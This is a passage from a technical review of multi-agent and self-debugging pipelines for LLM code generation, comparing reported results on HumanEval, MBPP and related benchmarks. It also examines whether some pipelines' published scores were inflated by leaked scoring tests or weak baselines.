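In most experiments, most of the gain from self-debugging comes in the first two or three rounds. Arimbur's models made 76% to 95% of their four-round gain in the first two rounds. In Verma's experiment with eight retries, about half of the gain came in the first two. With *S* (2025), a method that debugs several candidate programs in parallel, the benefit flattened after two or three rounds, so the method uses two.

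Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, fitted a curve to this decline for 18 models on HumanEval. They model the effectiveness of attempt t as

$$E(t) = E_0 e^{-\lambda t}$$

where E₀ is the share of problems that the first draft solves and λ is the rate of decay. The number of attempts after which effectiveness has fallen by θ per cent is ln(100 / (100 − θ)) / λ, rounded up. For Llama 3.1 8B, λ is 1.11. Effectiveness halves after 0.62 attempts, which rounds up to one, and falls by 80% after 1.44, which rounds up to two. Most of the models lost 60% to 80% of their effectiveness within two or three attempts. The curve fits some models poorly, including GPT-4, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved everything too quickly to fit at all.

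Stronger models stop benefiting from repeated repairs sooner. In *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025), an earlier paper by Adnan, Xu and Kuhn, GPT-4 was gaining almost nothing by its third repair attempt, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was still improving at its fifth.

The success rate can fall with each round of repair even if repair itself stays equally effective, because the problems that remain are harder than the ones already solved. Fresh attempts show the same decline. In the invented example above, which involves no repair, the first draft solves 35% of the tasks, the second solves 25% of what remains, and the third solves 18% of what is left after that.

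Adnan and Kuhn's second experiment is more informative because it holds the number of attempts at six. The system clears the conversation and starts again from the task description at the point where the curve predicts a 50% or 80% loss. Restarting at the 50% point raised Llama 3.1 8B from 72.6% to 82.3%, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B from 84.1% to 92.1%, and an instruction-tuned Mistral model from 54.3% to 62.8%. Models that already scored 89% or more changed by between −0.6 and +3.0 points. Llama and DeepSeek reached the 50% point after a single attempt, so the best results came from abandoning a failed program almost immediately. MapCoder similarly moves to a new plan, but allows several repairs first.

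## Separate agents or one conversation: does the splitting itself help?

Pipelines with separate roles do something like Adnan and Kuhn's restarts at every step, because each agent starts with its own prompt and reads only what the others pass on. But most of these pipelines are homogeneous, meaning that all their agents run on the same model. MetaGPT's architect and engineer differ only in their instructions, tools and place in the order of work, so one model could play both roles in turn in a single conversation. Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* that this would work about as well and cost less.

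### When one model can stand in for several agents

Xu and colleagues describe a workflow as a set of agents and the rules that connect them. Each agent has a base model, a system prompt (the instructions that set its role) and a set of tools. At each step, the rules determine the next agent from the history. That agent's model receives its system prompt and the history, writes a message and may run a tool. The message and any tool result are added to the history. The single-agent version keeps one conversation and swaps in the role prompt for each step.

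Their proposition is that the two versions produce the same transcripts, with the same probabilities:

$$H_T^{\text{single}} \overset{d}{=} H_T^{\text{multi}}$$

H_T is the full record of a run after T steps, and the d means that the two sides have the same distribution. Three conditions must hold:

- A tool gives the same result whenever it gets the same input.
- The rules that choose the next agent use only the visible history and the tool outputs.
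- The model picks its tokens by a fixed rule, such as greedy decoding, or both versions use the same random numbers.

The proof is by induction. Both versions start from the same task. If their histories match up to some step, the rules choose the same agent, and the same model continues the same text in both versions. The next message therefore has the same distribution in both, and so does the history that includes it. A language model keeps no memory between calls apart from the text in its prompt, so it makes no difference whether that text is in one window or several.

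The first condition can fail in an ordinary coding pipeline, because a test with a five-second limit, like AgentCoder's, may pass on one run and time out on the next. The third condition is stricter than necessary, since independent random draws from the same distribution would also give matching distributions.

A bigger problem is that the proof also assumes each separate agent reads the same context as the single conversation. This assumption isn't among the three conditions, and most coding pipelines don't meet it. AgentCoder's test designer never sees the code, MapCoder gives each planning call only one example problem, and MetaGPT's agents read only the documents they subscribe to.

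The program that Xu and colleagues ran doesn't reproduce these limits. It appends each new role prompt to one conversation history as a user message and keeps everything before it. A model playing the test designer would therefore have the programmer's instructions, reasoning and code in its context. Because the two pipelines in the experiments give the model different text, the proposition doesn't predict their results.

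### What the attention cache saves

Appending to one conversation saves money because of caching. When a model reads a prompt, it computes numbers for each token, called keys and values, that it uses again when processing later tokens. A server can store these numbers in a KV cache and reuse them if the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. If something near the start changes, such as the system prompt, the server has to recompute everything after it. The version in the proposition swaps the system prompt, so it is not the version that saves money.

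Xu and colleagues write the costs as

$$C_{\text{multi}} \propto \sum_{t} \left(L_t + \text{gen}_t\right) \qquad C_{\text{single}} \propto \sum_{t} \left(\Delta L_t + \text{gen}_t\right)$$

where L_t is the length of the prompt at step t, ΔL_t is the part of it that is new since the last step, and gen_t is the number of tokens the model writes. Separate agents pay to process the whole prompt at every step, and a single conversation pays only for the new part.

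Suppose three roles work on a 500-token task. Each role has a 200-token prompt, reads everything written so far and writes 300 tokens. Separate agents process 700, 1,000 and 1,300 input tokens, for a total of 3,000. A single conversation processes 700 input tokens for the first role and only the 200-token prompt for each later role, for a total of 1,100. Both setups write 900 tokens.

The saving on a real bill is smaller because providers also charge for cached tokens. *MACGen* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-4o's cached input at half the normal price, and *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol's at a tenth. The single conversation in the example rereads 2,500 cached tokens, so its input would cost as much as 2,350 fresh tokens at GPT-4o's rate and 1,350 at GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 3,000 for separate agents.

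### AFlow and OneFlow on HumanEval and MBPP

Xu and colleagues tested the idea on pipelines designed by a search algorithm. The best known of these searches, *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), treats a pipeline as a short Python program that calls a model, and has a second model improve the program by trial and error. It starts from a blank template and some ready-made operators, including ones for writing an answer, reviewing and revising it, running tests, and writing several answers and choosing the most consistent one.

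Zhang and colleagues set aside 20% of each benchmark for validation and keep the problems on which the blank template's scores vary most. In each round, the algorithm picks one of the best pipelines so far or, to avoid getting stuck, sometimes the blank template. The second model reads a log of that pipeline's errors, along with earlier changes that helped or hurt, and edits the prompts or the code. The new pipeline then runs on the validation problems. Zhang and colleagues report an average gain of 5.7% over hand-designed methods on six benchmarks, two of them HumanEval and MBPP.

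Xu and colleagues' own search, OneFlow, scores pipelines on cost as well as accuracy, and adds another model that reviews each proposal for cost. It tends to find pipelines with fewer agents and longer prompts. The table gives results with GPT-4o mini on 131 HumanEval tasks and 341 MBPP problems. The costs are for the whole set.

| Method | HumanEval | Cost | MBPP | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 89.1% | not reported | 72.6% | not reported |
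| Chain-of-thought prompt | 90.3% | not reported | 73.3% | not reported |
| AFlow, separate agents | 90.1% | $0.198 | 78.8% | $0.393 |
| AFlow, one conversation | 91.1% | $0.198 | 78.8% | $0.283 |
| OneFlow, separate agents | 91.6% | $0.026 | 81.1% | $0.070 |
| OneFlow, one conversation | 92.1% | $0.020 | 81.4% | $0.063 |

One conversation did as well as separate agents in every case. HumanEval is a weak test of this, because AFlow with separate agents solved only about one more task than a direct prompt. On MBPP, AFlow with separate agents scored 6 points higher than a direct prompt, and the full gain remained when one model played every role in a single conversation.

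Merging a pipeline's agents into one conversation cut costs far less than designing a shorter pipeline. Merging AFlow's agents saved nothing on HumanEval and 28% on MBPP. Xu and colleagues estimated the single-conversation costs from the final message list, assuming an ideal cache. AFlow's HumanEval pipeline generated about 1,900 tokens per problem, and caching doesn't reduce the cost of output tokens. Replacing AFlow's pipeline with OneFlow's, with the agents still separate, cut the cost by 87% on HumanEval and 82% on MBPP.

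Xu and colleagues also ran Qwen-3 8B on their own server, where they could measure the time.

| Method | HumanEval | Seconds per problem | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 83.5% | 2.6 | 213 | 74 |
| AFlow, separate agents | 86.8% | 55.0 | 2,302 | 1,753 |
| AFlow, one conversation | 90.5% | 53.5 | 3,269 | 1,739 |
| OneFlow, separate agents | 87.0% | 4.3 | 920 | 148 |
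| OneFlow, one conversation | 87.4% | 4.8 | 1,288 | 159 |

AFlow solved about five more tasks when run as one conversation instead of as separate agents. OneFlow's score hardly changed, but it ran 12% slower and the server finished 31% fewer problems per second. Both used about 40% more input tokens in one conversation, but the extra text didn't hurt accuracy on these short Python exercises.

### When a shared conversation does harm

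Separate contexts may help by keeping judgements independent and irrelevant text out of the prompt. Huang and colleagues' test-writing experiments offer some support for the first benefit, as does AgentCoder, whose merged agent solved fewer tasks than its separate agents.

Yu, Lee and colleagues tested separation more directly. Their pipeline, MACGen, has a planner, a security advisor, a coder and a reviewer, and each receives only finished documents from the earlier stages. In a second version, the planner, advisor and coder receive everything the earlier agents wrote, including their intermediate reasoning, and the reviewer does its functional and security checks in one session instead of two. The table gives the share of programs that both worked and resisted the attacks in each benchmark. The benchmarks are CWEval, with 119 short tasks, and BaxBench, with 392 tasks that each require a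 complete server application.

| Benchmark and model | Direct prompt | Shared context | Separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval, GPT-4o mini | 46.2% | 46.2% | 66.4% |
| CWEval, GPT-4o | 50.4% | 68.9% | 70.6% |
| BaxBench, GPT-4o mini | 10.8% | 19.6% | 21.9% |
| BaxBench, GPT-4o | 21.2% | 22.4% | 31.1% |

In two of the four cases, sharing the context removed all or nearly all of the pipeline's gain. GPT-4o mini dropped back to its direct-prompt score on CWEval, mostly because fewer of its programs worked. With a shared context, 52.9% passed the functional tests, against 74.8% with separate contexts. Yu, Lee and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model's limited capacity, and GPT-4o's loss on BaxBench to the harder tasks. Both explanations are plausible, but if both hold, GPT-4o mini should lose the most on BaxBench, where it lost only 2.3 points.

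The paper also gives an example of one agent swaying another. A C program used the function `realpath` to look up the full path of a file that didn't exist yet, so it got back an empty value. In a shared dialogue, the functionality critic read the security critic's comments first, then wrote about security as well and missed the bug.

Shared dialogue can also use many tokens. INDICT, an earlier system in which a safety critic and a helpfulness critic exchange messages, used 1.41 million tokens on 25 Python tasks, against 221,000 for MACGen. Only 3% of INDICT's input came from the cache, so caching saved very little under the cost formula.

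A fresh context can help even without separate roles. Lyu and colleagues tested this on three hard tasks from ProgramBench, in which an agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and a runnable copy of the original. A single agent worked for 8 to 12 hours, until its score was rising only slowly. One run then continued the same conversation, which the software shortened automatically, while another started a new conversation every three hours and kept the code written so far.

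Across two GPT Sol models, the fresh conversations led over the first hour in all six comparisons but finished clearly higher in only one. In that one, the agent in the old conversation spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the only open item in its notes, and six hours later it still passed the same tests. The agents in fresh conversations read the manual, tried a range of options and gained 10 to 20 tests within half an hour. Lyu and colleagues also restarted from the same code with a team of subagents. The team improved the score sooner, but at equal cost it did no better than one agent with a fresh context.

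### How much a message can leave out

*When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of when separate contexts improve results. It starts from the claim that a chain of agents can reproduce any single conversation if every agent passes on its entire context, which is the converse of Xu and colleagues' proposition. When the chain and the single conversation work through the same subtasks, any difference between them comes from what the agents' messages leave out.

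They call the message from one agent to the next a relay. Let R be the relay, C the sender's full context, X the next agent's subtask and Y the result it must produce. The relay loss is

$$\Delta = I(C; Y \mid X) - I(R; Y \mid X)$$

where I(C; Y | X) is mutual information, a measure of how much C tells you about Y when you already know X. Suppose a planner reads that a string can have 100,000 characters and leaves this out of the plan. If the coder sees only the plan, the relay loss is positive. If the coder also receives the problem statement, as in MapCoder, the omission costs nothing, because the limit is already part of X.

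An information bottleneck is a way of compressing data while keeping the part that predicts something else. Applied to a relay, it means making this quantity small:

$$I(C; R) - \beta\, I(R; Y \mid X)$$

The first term is how much of the context the relay carries. The second is how much it tells the next agent about the right result, and β sets the weight of that. If the agent passes on everything, the first term becomes H(C), all the information in the context. Subtracting the relay's value from that of the full context gives the gain from splitting:

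$$G = H(C \mid R) - \beta \Delta$$

H(C | R) is how much context the relay removes. Splitting helps when this exceeds β times the relevant information lost. Yu, Zhou and colleagues read β as a stand-in for the next model's ability. A weak model has a low β because irrelevant text distracts it, while a strong model has a high β because it can find what it needs in a long context. In an invented example, a relay removes 1,000 bits of context and loses 5 bits that mattered. The gain is 500 with β = 100 and −1,000 with β = 400, so the same relay helps the weak model and hurts the strong one.

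To test this, they compared separate workers with a single agent that went through the same subtasks in one conversation. They sorted the benchmarks by how long a relay must be to lose no information. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, one worker finds an object and the next one uses it, so the relay only has to include the object's location. In WorkBench, which simulates office software, the next worker needs exact IDs and timestamps. The table gives the gain from separate workers in percentage points.

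| Benchmark | Relay needed | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | short | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| WideSearch (web research) | short | +7.9 | +6.3 | +2.8 |
| TravelPlanner, common-sense checks | short | +1.1 | +18.3 | +2.8 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | longer | +8.0 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| TravelPlanner, hard constraints | longer | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |
| WorkBench | longest | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |

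The strongest model gained least on four of the six rows, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that the weakest model gains most, but on three rows it gained less than GPT-4o mini. The size of the gain depends on the baseline too. On ALFWorld, a single agent left to work in its own way scored 36.6% with the weakest model, 50.7% with GPT-4o mini and 90.3% with the strongest. Separate workers scored 54.5%, 55.2% and 89.5%, a large gain for the weakest model, a modest one for GPT-4o mini and none for the strongest.

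None of these benchmarks involves code generation, and Yu, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure β and judged relay lengths by reading the tasks. Because β can take any value, the formula can fit a gain or a loss on any task where the relay loses something. Still, it is a plausible explanation of the coding results. A HumanEval docstring is short and every role usually gets it in full, so separate contexts remove little and lose little. MACGen's agents accumulate guidelines, drafts and reasoning, so a relay has more to remove.

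The benefit can also depend on the model in ways that its general strength doesn't explain. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) compares a pipeline with a single agent at writing formal system models in a specialised language, with ten runs per stage. The pipeline raised the share of outputs with valid syntax from 50% to 100% for DeepSeek-V4 and from 0% to 80% for Qwen3-max, while Sonnet 4.6 reached 100% as a single agent. At a later stage, which required working code to build the system model, the pipeline raised DeepSeek-V4 from zero to ten successes out of ten and Qwen3-max from zero to four. Sonnet 4.6 never succeeded at that stage, despite having the best syntax results of the three.

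### A different base model for each role

Two base models can't share one conversation's cache, because each computes its own keys and values, so a mixed-model pipeline is one design that Xu and colleagues' method can't reproduce efficiently. In a pilot, they used AFlow's search to build pipelines that combine GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| AFlow pipeline | HumanEval | MBPP | MBPP cost |
|---|---|---|---|
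| GPT-4o mini only | 90.1% | 78.8% | $0.39 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku only | 90.8% | 83.6% | $2.39 |
| Both models | 87.0% | 80.0% | $0.34 |

On HumanEval, the mixed pipeline did worse than either model's own pipeline and worse than a direct prompt to GPT-4o mini. On MBPP, it scored between those two pipelines and cost a seventh as much as Haiku alone. The search had 20 rounds, and its instructions required the designer model to give both models a meaningful role, so the designer couldn't use only the better one. Xu and colleagues say a well-designed mixed pipeline could do better, for example by sending only the hard problems to a strong reasoning model.

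Lyu and colleagues tried a different mix, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the main agent and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna as its helpers. On 30 tasks that require writing a whole Python library, the mixed team passed 65.3% of the hidden tests and Sol alone passed 67.7%. On 30 ProgramBench tasks, the mixed team scored 74.0% and Sol alone scored 76.2%. The mixed team also cost more than Sol alone on both sets.

Mixing models has worked better when the stronger model did the checking, for example when GPT-4 explained Code Llama's errors or GPT-5.6-sol wrote tests for a Qwen repair agent.

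### Automatically designed pipelines against a simple vote

AFlow's gains look smaller against a stronger single-model baseline. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six automatic systems with self-consistency, in which one model writes several chain-of-thought answers, in this case five, and the most common one is chosen. The coding benchmark was 168 test problems from SWE-Bench Lite, which, like SWE-bench Verified, consists of real bug reports.

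| System | GPT-4o | Cost | GPT-5 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain-of-thought answer | 20.0% | $26 | 43.9% | $15 |
| Five answers and a vote | 22.0% | $168 | 57.1% | $286 |
| DyLAN | 19.3% | $231 | 56.0% | $227 |
| MAS-Orchestra | 17.6% | $83 | 41.8% | $84 |
| MAS-Zero | 15.2% | $1,211 | 45.5% | $998 |
| MaAS | 12.2% | $36 | 32.7% | $95 |
| AFlow | 10.6% | $903 | 39.1% | $998 |
| ADAS | 9.0% | $104 | 27.2% | $125 |

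No system beat the vote, and with GPT-4o none beat even a single answer. DyLAN came closest. It starts with four agents (here an assistant, a programmer, a code reviewer and a software engineer) and keeps those a model ranks highest. With GPT-5 it solved about two fewer problems than the vote and cost a fifth less, which doesn't fit the paper's general conclusion that these systems do worse at up to ten times the cost.

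The comparison is somewhat biased against the automatic systems. Jwalapuram and colleagues report the best score from several sets of runs for the two baselines. Their cost figures include the search for a pipeline, a one-time expense that a user could spread over far more than 168 problems. They also let AFlow choose only among a direct answer, a chain-of-thought answer and a vote, with no operator for running tests. Running tests brought the clearest gains in MetaGPT and MapCoder, so these results are weak evidence about hand-built pipelines that execute their code.

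With those building blocks, it isn't surprising that AFlow often produced the baseline again. Seven of its 14 final pipelines across five benchmarks ran the same prompt three times and took a vote, and four of those seven scored below plain self-consistency.

Jwalapuram and colleagues also found little of the independence that separate agents are supposed to provide. Agents that share a base model tend to give the same answers, even when they don't see each other's work. On a set of graduate-level science questions, DyLAN's agents agreed immediately in about 70% of cases with GPT-4o and over 90% with GPT-5. Replacing the expert roles with four identical assistants raised accuracy from 53.4% to 54.4%. MAS-Zero has a verifier choose among nine candidate answers, and with GPT-4o the verifier picked the first one listed more than 45% of the time.

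The one clear success was a pipeline the researchers designed by hand for their own synthetic task. Each problem buries several investors' trades in tables of share prices, and the model must work out who could first have reached a profit target. One agent works out the question's structure, another finds the relevant prices, and a third calculates from those prices alone. A Python script runs the investors in parallel and picks the winner. GPT-5 scored 96.5% with this pipeline and 57.0% with the vote, at a similar cost, while GPT-4o scored about 22% with both. Because the script also took over the coordination and the final comparison, GPT-5's 39-point gain can't be credited to separate contexts alone.

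## Measured gains over direct and chain-of-thought prompting, and why papers disagree on their size

The teams that built these pipelines reported large gains, mostly over a single direct or chain-of-thought prompt, which is a weaker baseline than a vote among several answers. The size of a gain also depends on which direct score a team used, and direct scores for the same model on the same benchmark can differ by 30 points between papers.

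### Scores from the original papers

The two tables list pass@1 scores with GPT-3.5 (which some papers call ChatGPT) and GPT-4. They include both scores when two groups report different results for the same method. MetaGPT is only in the second table because its developers ran these benchmarks with GPT-4.

| Method, GPT-3.5 | Reported by | HumanEval | MBPP | APPS | xCodeEval | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
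| Direct | Dong and colleagues | 57.3% | 52.2% | – | – | – |
| Direct | Islam and colleagues | 48.1% | 49.8% | 8.0% | 17.9% | 5.5% |
| Chain-of-thought | Dong and colleagues | 44.6% | 46.1% | – | – | – |
| Chain-of-thought | Islam and colleagues | 68.9% | 54.5% | 7.3% | 23.6% | 6.1% |
| Reflexion | Huang and colleagues | 68.1% | 70.0% | – | – | – |
| Reflexion | Islam and colleagues | 67.1% | 73.0% | – | – | – |
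| Self-Collaboration | Dong and colleagues | 74.4% | 68.2% | – | – | – |
| AgentCoder | Huang and colleagues | 79.9% | 89.9% | – | – | – |
| MapCoder | Islam and colleagues | 80.5% | 78.3% | 11.3% | 27.4% | 12.7% |

| Method, GPT-4 | Reported by | HumanEval | MBPP | APPS | xCodeEval | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Dong and colleagues | 67.6% | 68.3% | – | – | – |
| Direct | Islam and colleagues | 80.1% | 81.1% | 12.7% | 32.1% | 12.1% |
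| Chain-of-thought | Islam and colleagues | 89.0% | 82.4% | 11.3% | 36.8% | 5.5% |
| Reflexion | Islam and colleagues | 91.0% | 78.3% | – | – | – |
| Self-Collaboration | Dong and colleagues | 90.2% | 78.9% | – | – | – |
| MetaGPT | *MetaGPT* | 85.9% | 87.7% | – | – | – |
| AgentCoder | Huang and colleagues | 96.3% | 91.8% | – | – | – |
| MapCoder | Islam and colleagues | 93.9% | 83.1% | 22.0% | 45.3% | 28.5% |

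Every pipeline except Reflexion on MBPP beats the direct-prompting score its paper compares it with. On the contest sets, MapCoder with GPT-4 gains 9 points on APPS, 13 on xCodeEval and 16 on CodeContests. Its CodeContests scores all match whole numbers of problems out of 165, the size of the full test set, but not out of the 156 that Islam and colleagues state, which is probably a typo with two digits swapped. If so, GPT-4 solved 20 problems with a direct prompt and 47 with MapCoder.

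Dong and colleagues also ran Self-Collaboration on a different selection of APPS problems from the two harder levels. GPT-3.5 rose from 6.8% to 10.7% on interview problems and from 1.2% to 3.4% on competition problems. The competition result is a relative gain of 183%, but an absolute gain of only 2.2 percentage points.

### Chain-of-thought can lower the score

With GPT-4 on CodeContests, direct prompting solved 20 problems (12.1%) and chain-of-thought prompting solved nine (5.5%). Self-Planning and analogical prompting, which also add reasoning without running any code, solved 18 each. Chain-of-thought solved two fewer of the 150 APPS problems than direct prompting, but five more of the 106 xCodeEval problems. The CodeContests result comes from one model, though a loss of 11 problems is more than chance would usually produce.

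GPT-4's results on the easy tasks are harder to interpret. Chain-of-thought prompting raised its HumanEval score from 80.1% to 89.0% but lowered its HumanEval-ET score from 73.8% to 61.6%. The two benchmarks contain the same tasks, so if the scores come from the same run, the chain-of-thought programs passed the basic tests more often and the extra tests much less often. The scores are at least as likely to come from different runs.

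Published results differ even on whether chain-of-thought prompting helps GPT-3.5. On HumanEval, Dong and colleagues measured a drop of 12.7 points, while Islam and colleagues reported a gain of 20.8 points. Part of the reason is that Dong and colleagues added only "Let's think step by step" to the prompt and limited every reply to 512 tokens, so a long chain of reasoning could leave too little room for the program.

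In *Self-planning Code Generation with Large Language Models*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2023) measured how much the prompt matters by changing only the form of the reasoning. They used `code-davinci-002`, a version of Codex, throughout and scored it on HumanEval, excluding the eight tasks they used as prompt examples.

| Prompt for Codex | HumanEval |
|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step", one call | 18.0% |
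| Direct prompt | 48.1% |
| "Let's think step by step", reasoning and code in separate calls | 50.6% |
| Eight worked examples with reasoning in continuous prose | 50.6% |
| Eight worked examples without reasoning | 52.6% |
| Eight worked examples with reasoning in numbered steps | 53.9% |
| Eight worked examples with short plans (Self-Planning) | 60.3% |

Chain-of-thought scores on one model range from 18.0% to 53.9%. Examples with no reasoning produce most of the best version's gain over the direct prompt, and adding the reasoning solves only two more tasks. Short plans did better than detailed reasoning. Jiang and colleagues suggest that writing out every step in English is about as hard for the model as writing the program.

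### One model, several direct scores

Direct prompting should be the easiest method to reproduce, but its HumanEval scores vary just as much.

| Base model | Direct score | Reported by | Origin of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35.7% | *MetaGPT* | June 2023 version, reply scored as written |
| GPT-3.5 | 48.1% | Islam and colleagues | Copied from an experiment on Codex |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.3% | Dong and colleagues | March 2023 version |
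| GPT-3.5 | 57.7% | *MetaGPT* | June 2023 version, told to return only code |
| GPT-3.5 | 73.2% | Liu and colleagues | Baseline for HumanEval+ |
| GPT-4 | 67.0% | *MetaGPT* | Copied from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 |
| GPT-4 | 67.6% | Dong and colleagues | Own run |
| GPT-4 | 72.4% | *MetaGPT* | June 2023 version, reply scored as written |
| GPT-4 | 80.1% | Islam and colleagues | Probably copied from the Reflexion paper |
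| GPT-4 | 81.2% | *MetaGPT* | June 2023 version, code extracted from the reply |
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | Liu and colleagues | Baseline for HumanEval+ |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.9% | Huang and colleagues | Copied, source not named |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87.1% | Zhu and colleagues | Possibly a later version |

The largest problem is copied scores. Islam and colleagues note in a caption that some of their scores come from Jiang and colleagues and from Shinn and colleagues. But the rows labelled ChatGPT for direct prompting and Self-Planning exactly match the Codex scores on HumanEval, HumanEval-ET, MBPP and MBPP-ET, and so do the chain-of-thought scores on the two MBPP sets. MapCoder's reported 67.3% gain on HumanEval therefore compares a pipeline running on ChatGPT with a direct prompt to an older model. On MBPP, the Codex experiment also gave the model only the English description, while MapCoder received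 an example test too.

Islam and colleagues report that direct prompting of ChatGPT scores 48.1% on HumanEval and 66.5% on HumanEval+. HumanEval+ has the same tasks with more tests, so a model can't do much better on it, and the 66.5% must come from a stronger model. MapCoder scored 71.3% on HumanEval+, a gain of 4.8 points, compared with an apparent gain of 32.4 points on HumanEval. With GPT-4, its gain on HumanEval+ was 1.8 points, or three tasks.

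Papers also differ in which model they call GPT-4. Islam and colleagues use the name for `gpt-4-1106-preview`, the first release of GPT-4 Turbo. Their direct-prompting score of 80.1% matches the 80% that Shinn and colleagues reported for GPT-4 before that release existed. Huang and colleagues list the same `gpt-4-1106-preview` in their code but treat GPT-4 Turbo as a separate model from GPT-4. The closest match for MapCoder's 93.9% on HumanEval is therefore AgentCoder's 89.6% with GPT-4 Turbo. AgentCoder's better-known 96.3% was obtained with a different model.

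Zhu and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo scores 87.1% on HumanEval and 63.4% on MBPP. The AgentCoder paper reports the same MBPP score for the model but only 57.9% on HumanEval, so Zhu and colleagues probably took their two scores from different sources.

Prompts and answer extraction account for much of the rest of the disagreement. MetaGPT reports that GPT-4 averaged 72.4% over five runs with the plain HumanEval prompt. Using a text pattern to pull the code out of each reply raised the average to 81.2%, because a correct function surrounded by English sentences doesn't run. Extraction alone didn't help GPT-3.5, but a system prompt telling it to return only Python, including the function's first line, raised its average from 35.7% to 57.7%. Repeated runs of the same setting stayed within about 4 points of each other. The paper nevertheless uses OpenAI's 67% as its main GPT-4 baseline.

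### The gains against stronger baselines

The next table shows the HumanEval gains recomputed in percentage points. The last column shows the gain over the highest direct score listed above for the same base model.

| Pipeline | Base model | Score | Gain over the paper's baseline | Gain over the highest direct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | GPT-3.5 | 67.1% | +19.0 | −6.1 |
| Self-Collaboration | GPT-3.5 | 74.4% | +17.1 | +1.2 |
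| AgentCoder | GPT-3.5 | 79.9% | +22.6 | +6.7 |
| MapCoder | GPT-3.5 | 80.5% | +32.4 | +7.3 |
| Reflexion | GPT-4 | 91.0% | +10.9 | +2.6 |
| Self-Collaboration | GPT-4 | 90.2% | +22.6 | +1.8 |
| MetaGPT | GPT-4 | 85.9% | +18.9 | −2.5 |
| AgentCoder | GPT-4 | 96.3% | +28.7 | +7.9 |
| AgentCoder | GPT-4 Turbo | 89.6% | +31.7 | +2.5 |
| MapCoder | GPT-4 Turbo | 93.9% | +13.8 | +6.8 |

The last column is a deliberately strict comparison with the best of several baselines, which may have used a different version of the model or a better prompt than the pipeline did. Against the 81.2% that the MetaGPT developers measured for GPT-4, the gains are 9.8 points for Reflexion, 9.0 for Self-Collaboration, 4.7 for MetaGPT and 15.1 for AgentCoder.

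The HumanEval+ runs give a fairer upper limit on MapCoder's gain, because Islam and colleagues ran them on the same model versions. Direct prompting would score at least about as high on HumanEval as on the stricter HumanEval+, so MapCoder's gain on HumanEval is at most about 14 points with ChatGPT and 12 with GPT-4 Turbo. In their later CodeSim paper, the same group measured 71.3% for direct prompting with ChatGPT, which would make the ChatGPT gain about 9 points.

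Gains on MBPP also shrink against a higher baseline. GPT-4 with a direct prompt scored 68.3% in tests by Dong and colleagues and 81.1% in the MapCoder paper. Self-Collaboration scored 78.9%, which is 10.6 points above the first baseline and 2.2 points below the second. The two groups used different subsets and prompts, so neither difference reliably measures the gain.

The contest results are more reliable. Islam and colleagues almost certainly ran the direct-prompting baselines on APPS, xCodeEval and CodeContests themselves, because neither of the papers they copied scores from covers those benchmarks. MapCoder with GPT-4 still beats the best prompt that runs no code by 7.3 points on APPS, 8.5 on xCodeEval and 16.4 on CodeContests. With ChatGPT the gains are 2.0, 3.8 and 5.4 points, or three, four and nine problems.

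### Which tests each pipeline could run

The risk that a pipeline repairs its code against the scoring tests is greatest on MBPP, whose standard prompt contains them.

| Pipeline | Tests it runs before answering | Overlap with MBPP's scoring tests |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Collaboration | None in the main experiments | Possibly in the prompt, as text |
| Reflexion | Up to six it writes itself | None by design, but its code checks the hidden tests before repairing |
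| MetaGPT | Unit tests it writes itself | None by design |
| AgentCoder | Tests from the test designer | Unclear |
| MapCoder | Visible examples | None, because the example is left out of scoring |

Shinn and colleagues, who introduced Reflexion, argue that a method that uses the benchmark's own tests should not report a pass@1 score, and they criticise Self-Debugging and AlphaCode on those grounds. A 2025 study by Chen and colleagues found that Reflexion breaks the same rule. The tests Reflexion writes for itself were also much weaker on MBPP, where programs that passed them were still wrong 16.3% of the time, against 1.4% on HumanEval.

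It is harder to tell whether AgentCoder repaired its programs against the tests that scored them. Huang and colleagues print the script that serves as its test executor. In each round, the script calls one function that records a score and another that collects the error message for the programmer agent. Both functions join the program to the tests in a field called `test_list`, which is also the name of the field that holds the three scoring tests in MBPP's public data. If the script left that field unchanged, the programmer agent received error messages from the scoring tests.

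The `test_list` field may instead hold generated tests. HumanEval's data has no such field, so the developers must have created one for that benchmark, perhaps for the test designer's output. In that case, the score this script records would be the pass rate on AgentCoder's own tests, and the published scores would have to come from somewhere else.

The MBPP-ET results add to the doubt about AgentCoder's scores. The extra tests lower most GPT-4 scores sharply, by 26.4 points for the direct prompt in the MapCoder paper, 25.4 for MapCoder and 16.8 for Self-Collaboration. AgentCoder with GPT-4 scores 91.8% on both MBPP and MBPP-ET. With GPT-4 Turbo it scores 91.4% on both, and with GPT-3.5 it drops only 0.8 points. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the test designer's rigorous tests. That explanation is weak because about one in ten of those tests is wrong, and AgentCoder with GPT-4 loses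 10.3 points between HumanEval and HumanEval-ET. A loop that received the extended tests as feedback would produce this pattern on MBPP, though other evaluation errors might too. Until someone reruns AgentCoder with the scoring tests kept out of the loop, its MBPP scores are poor evidence for the design.

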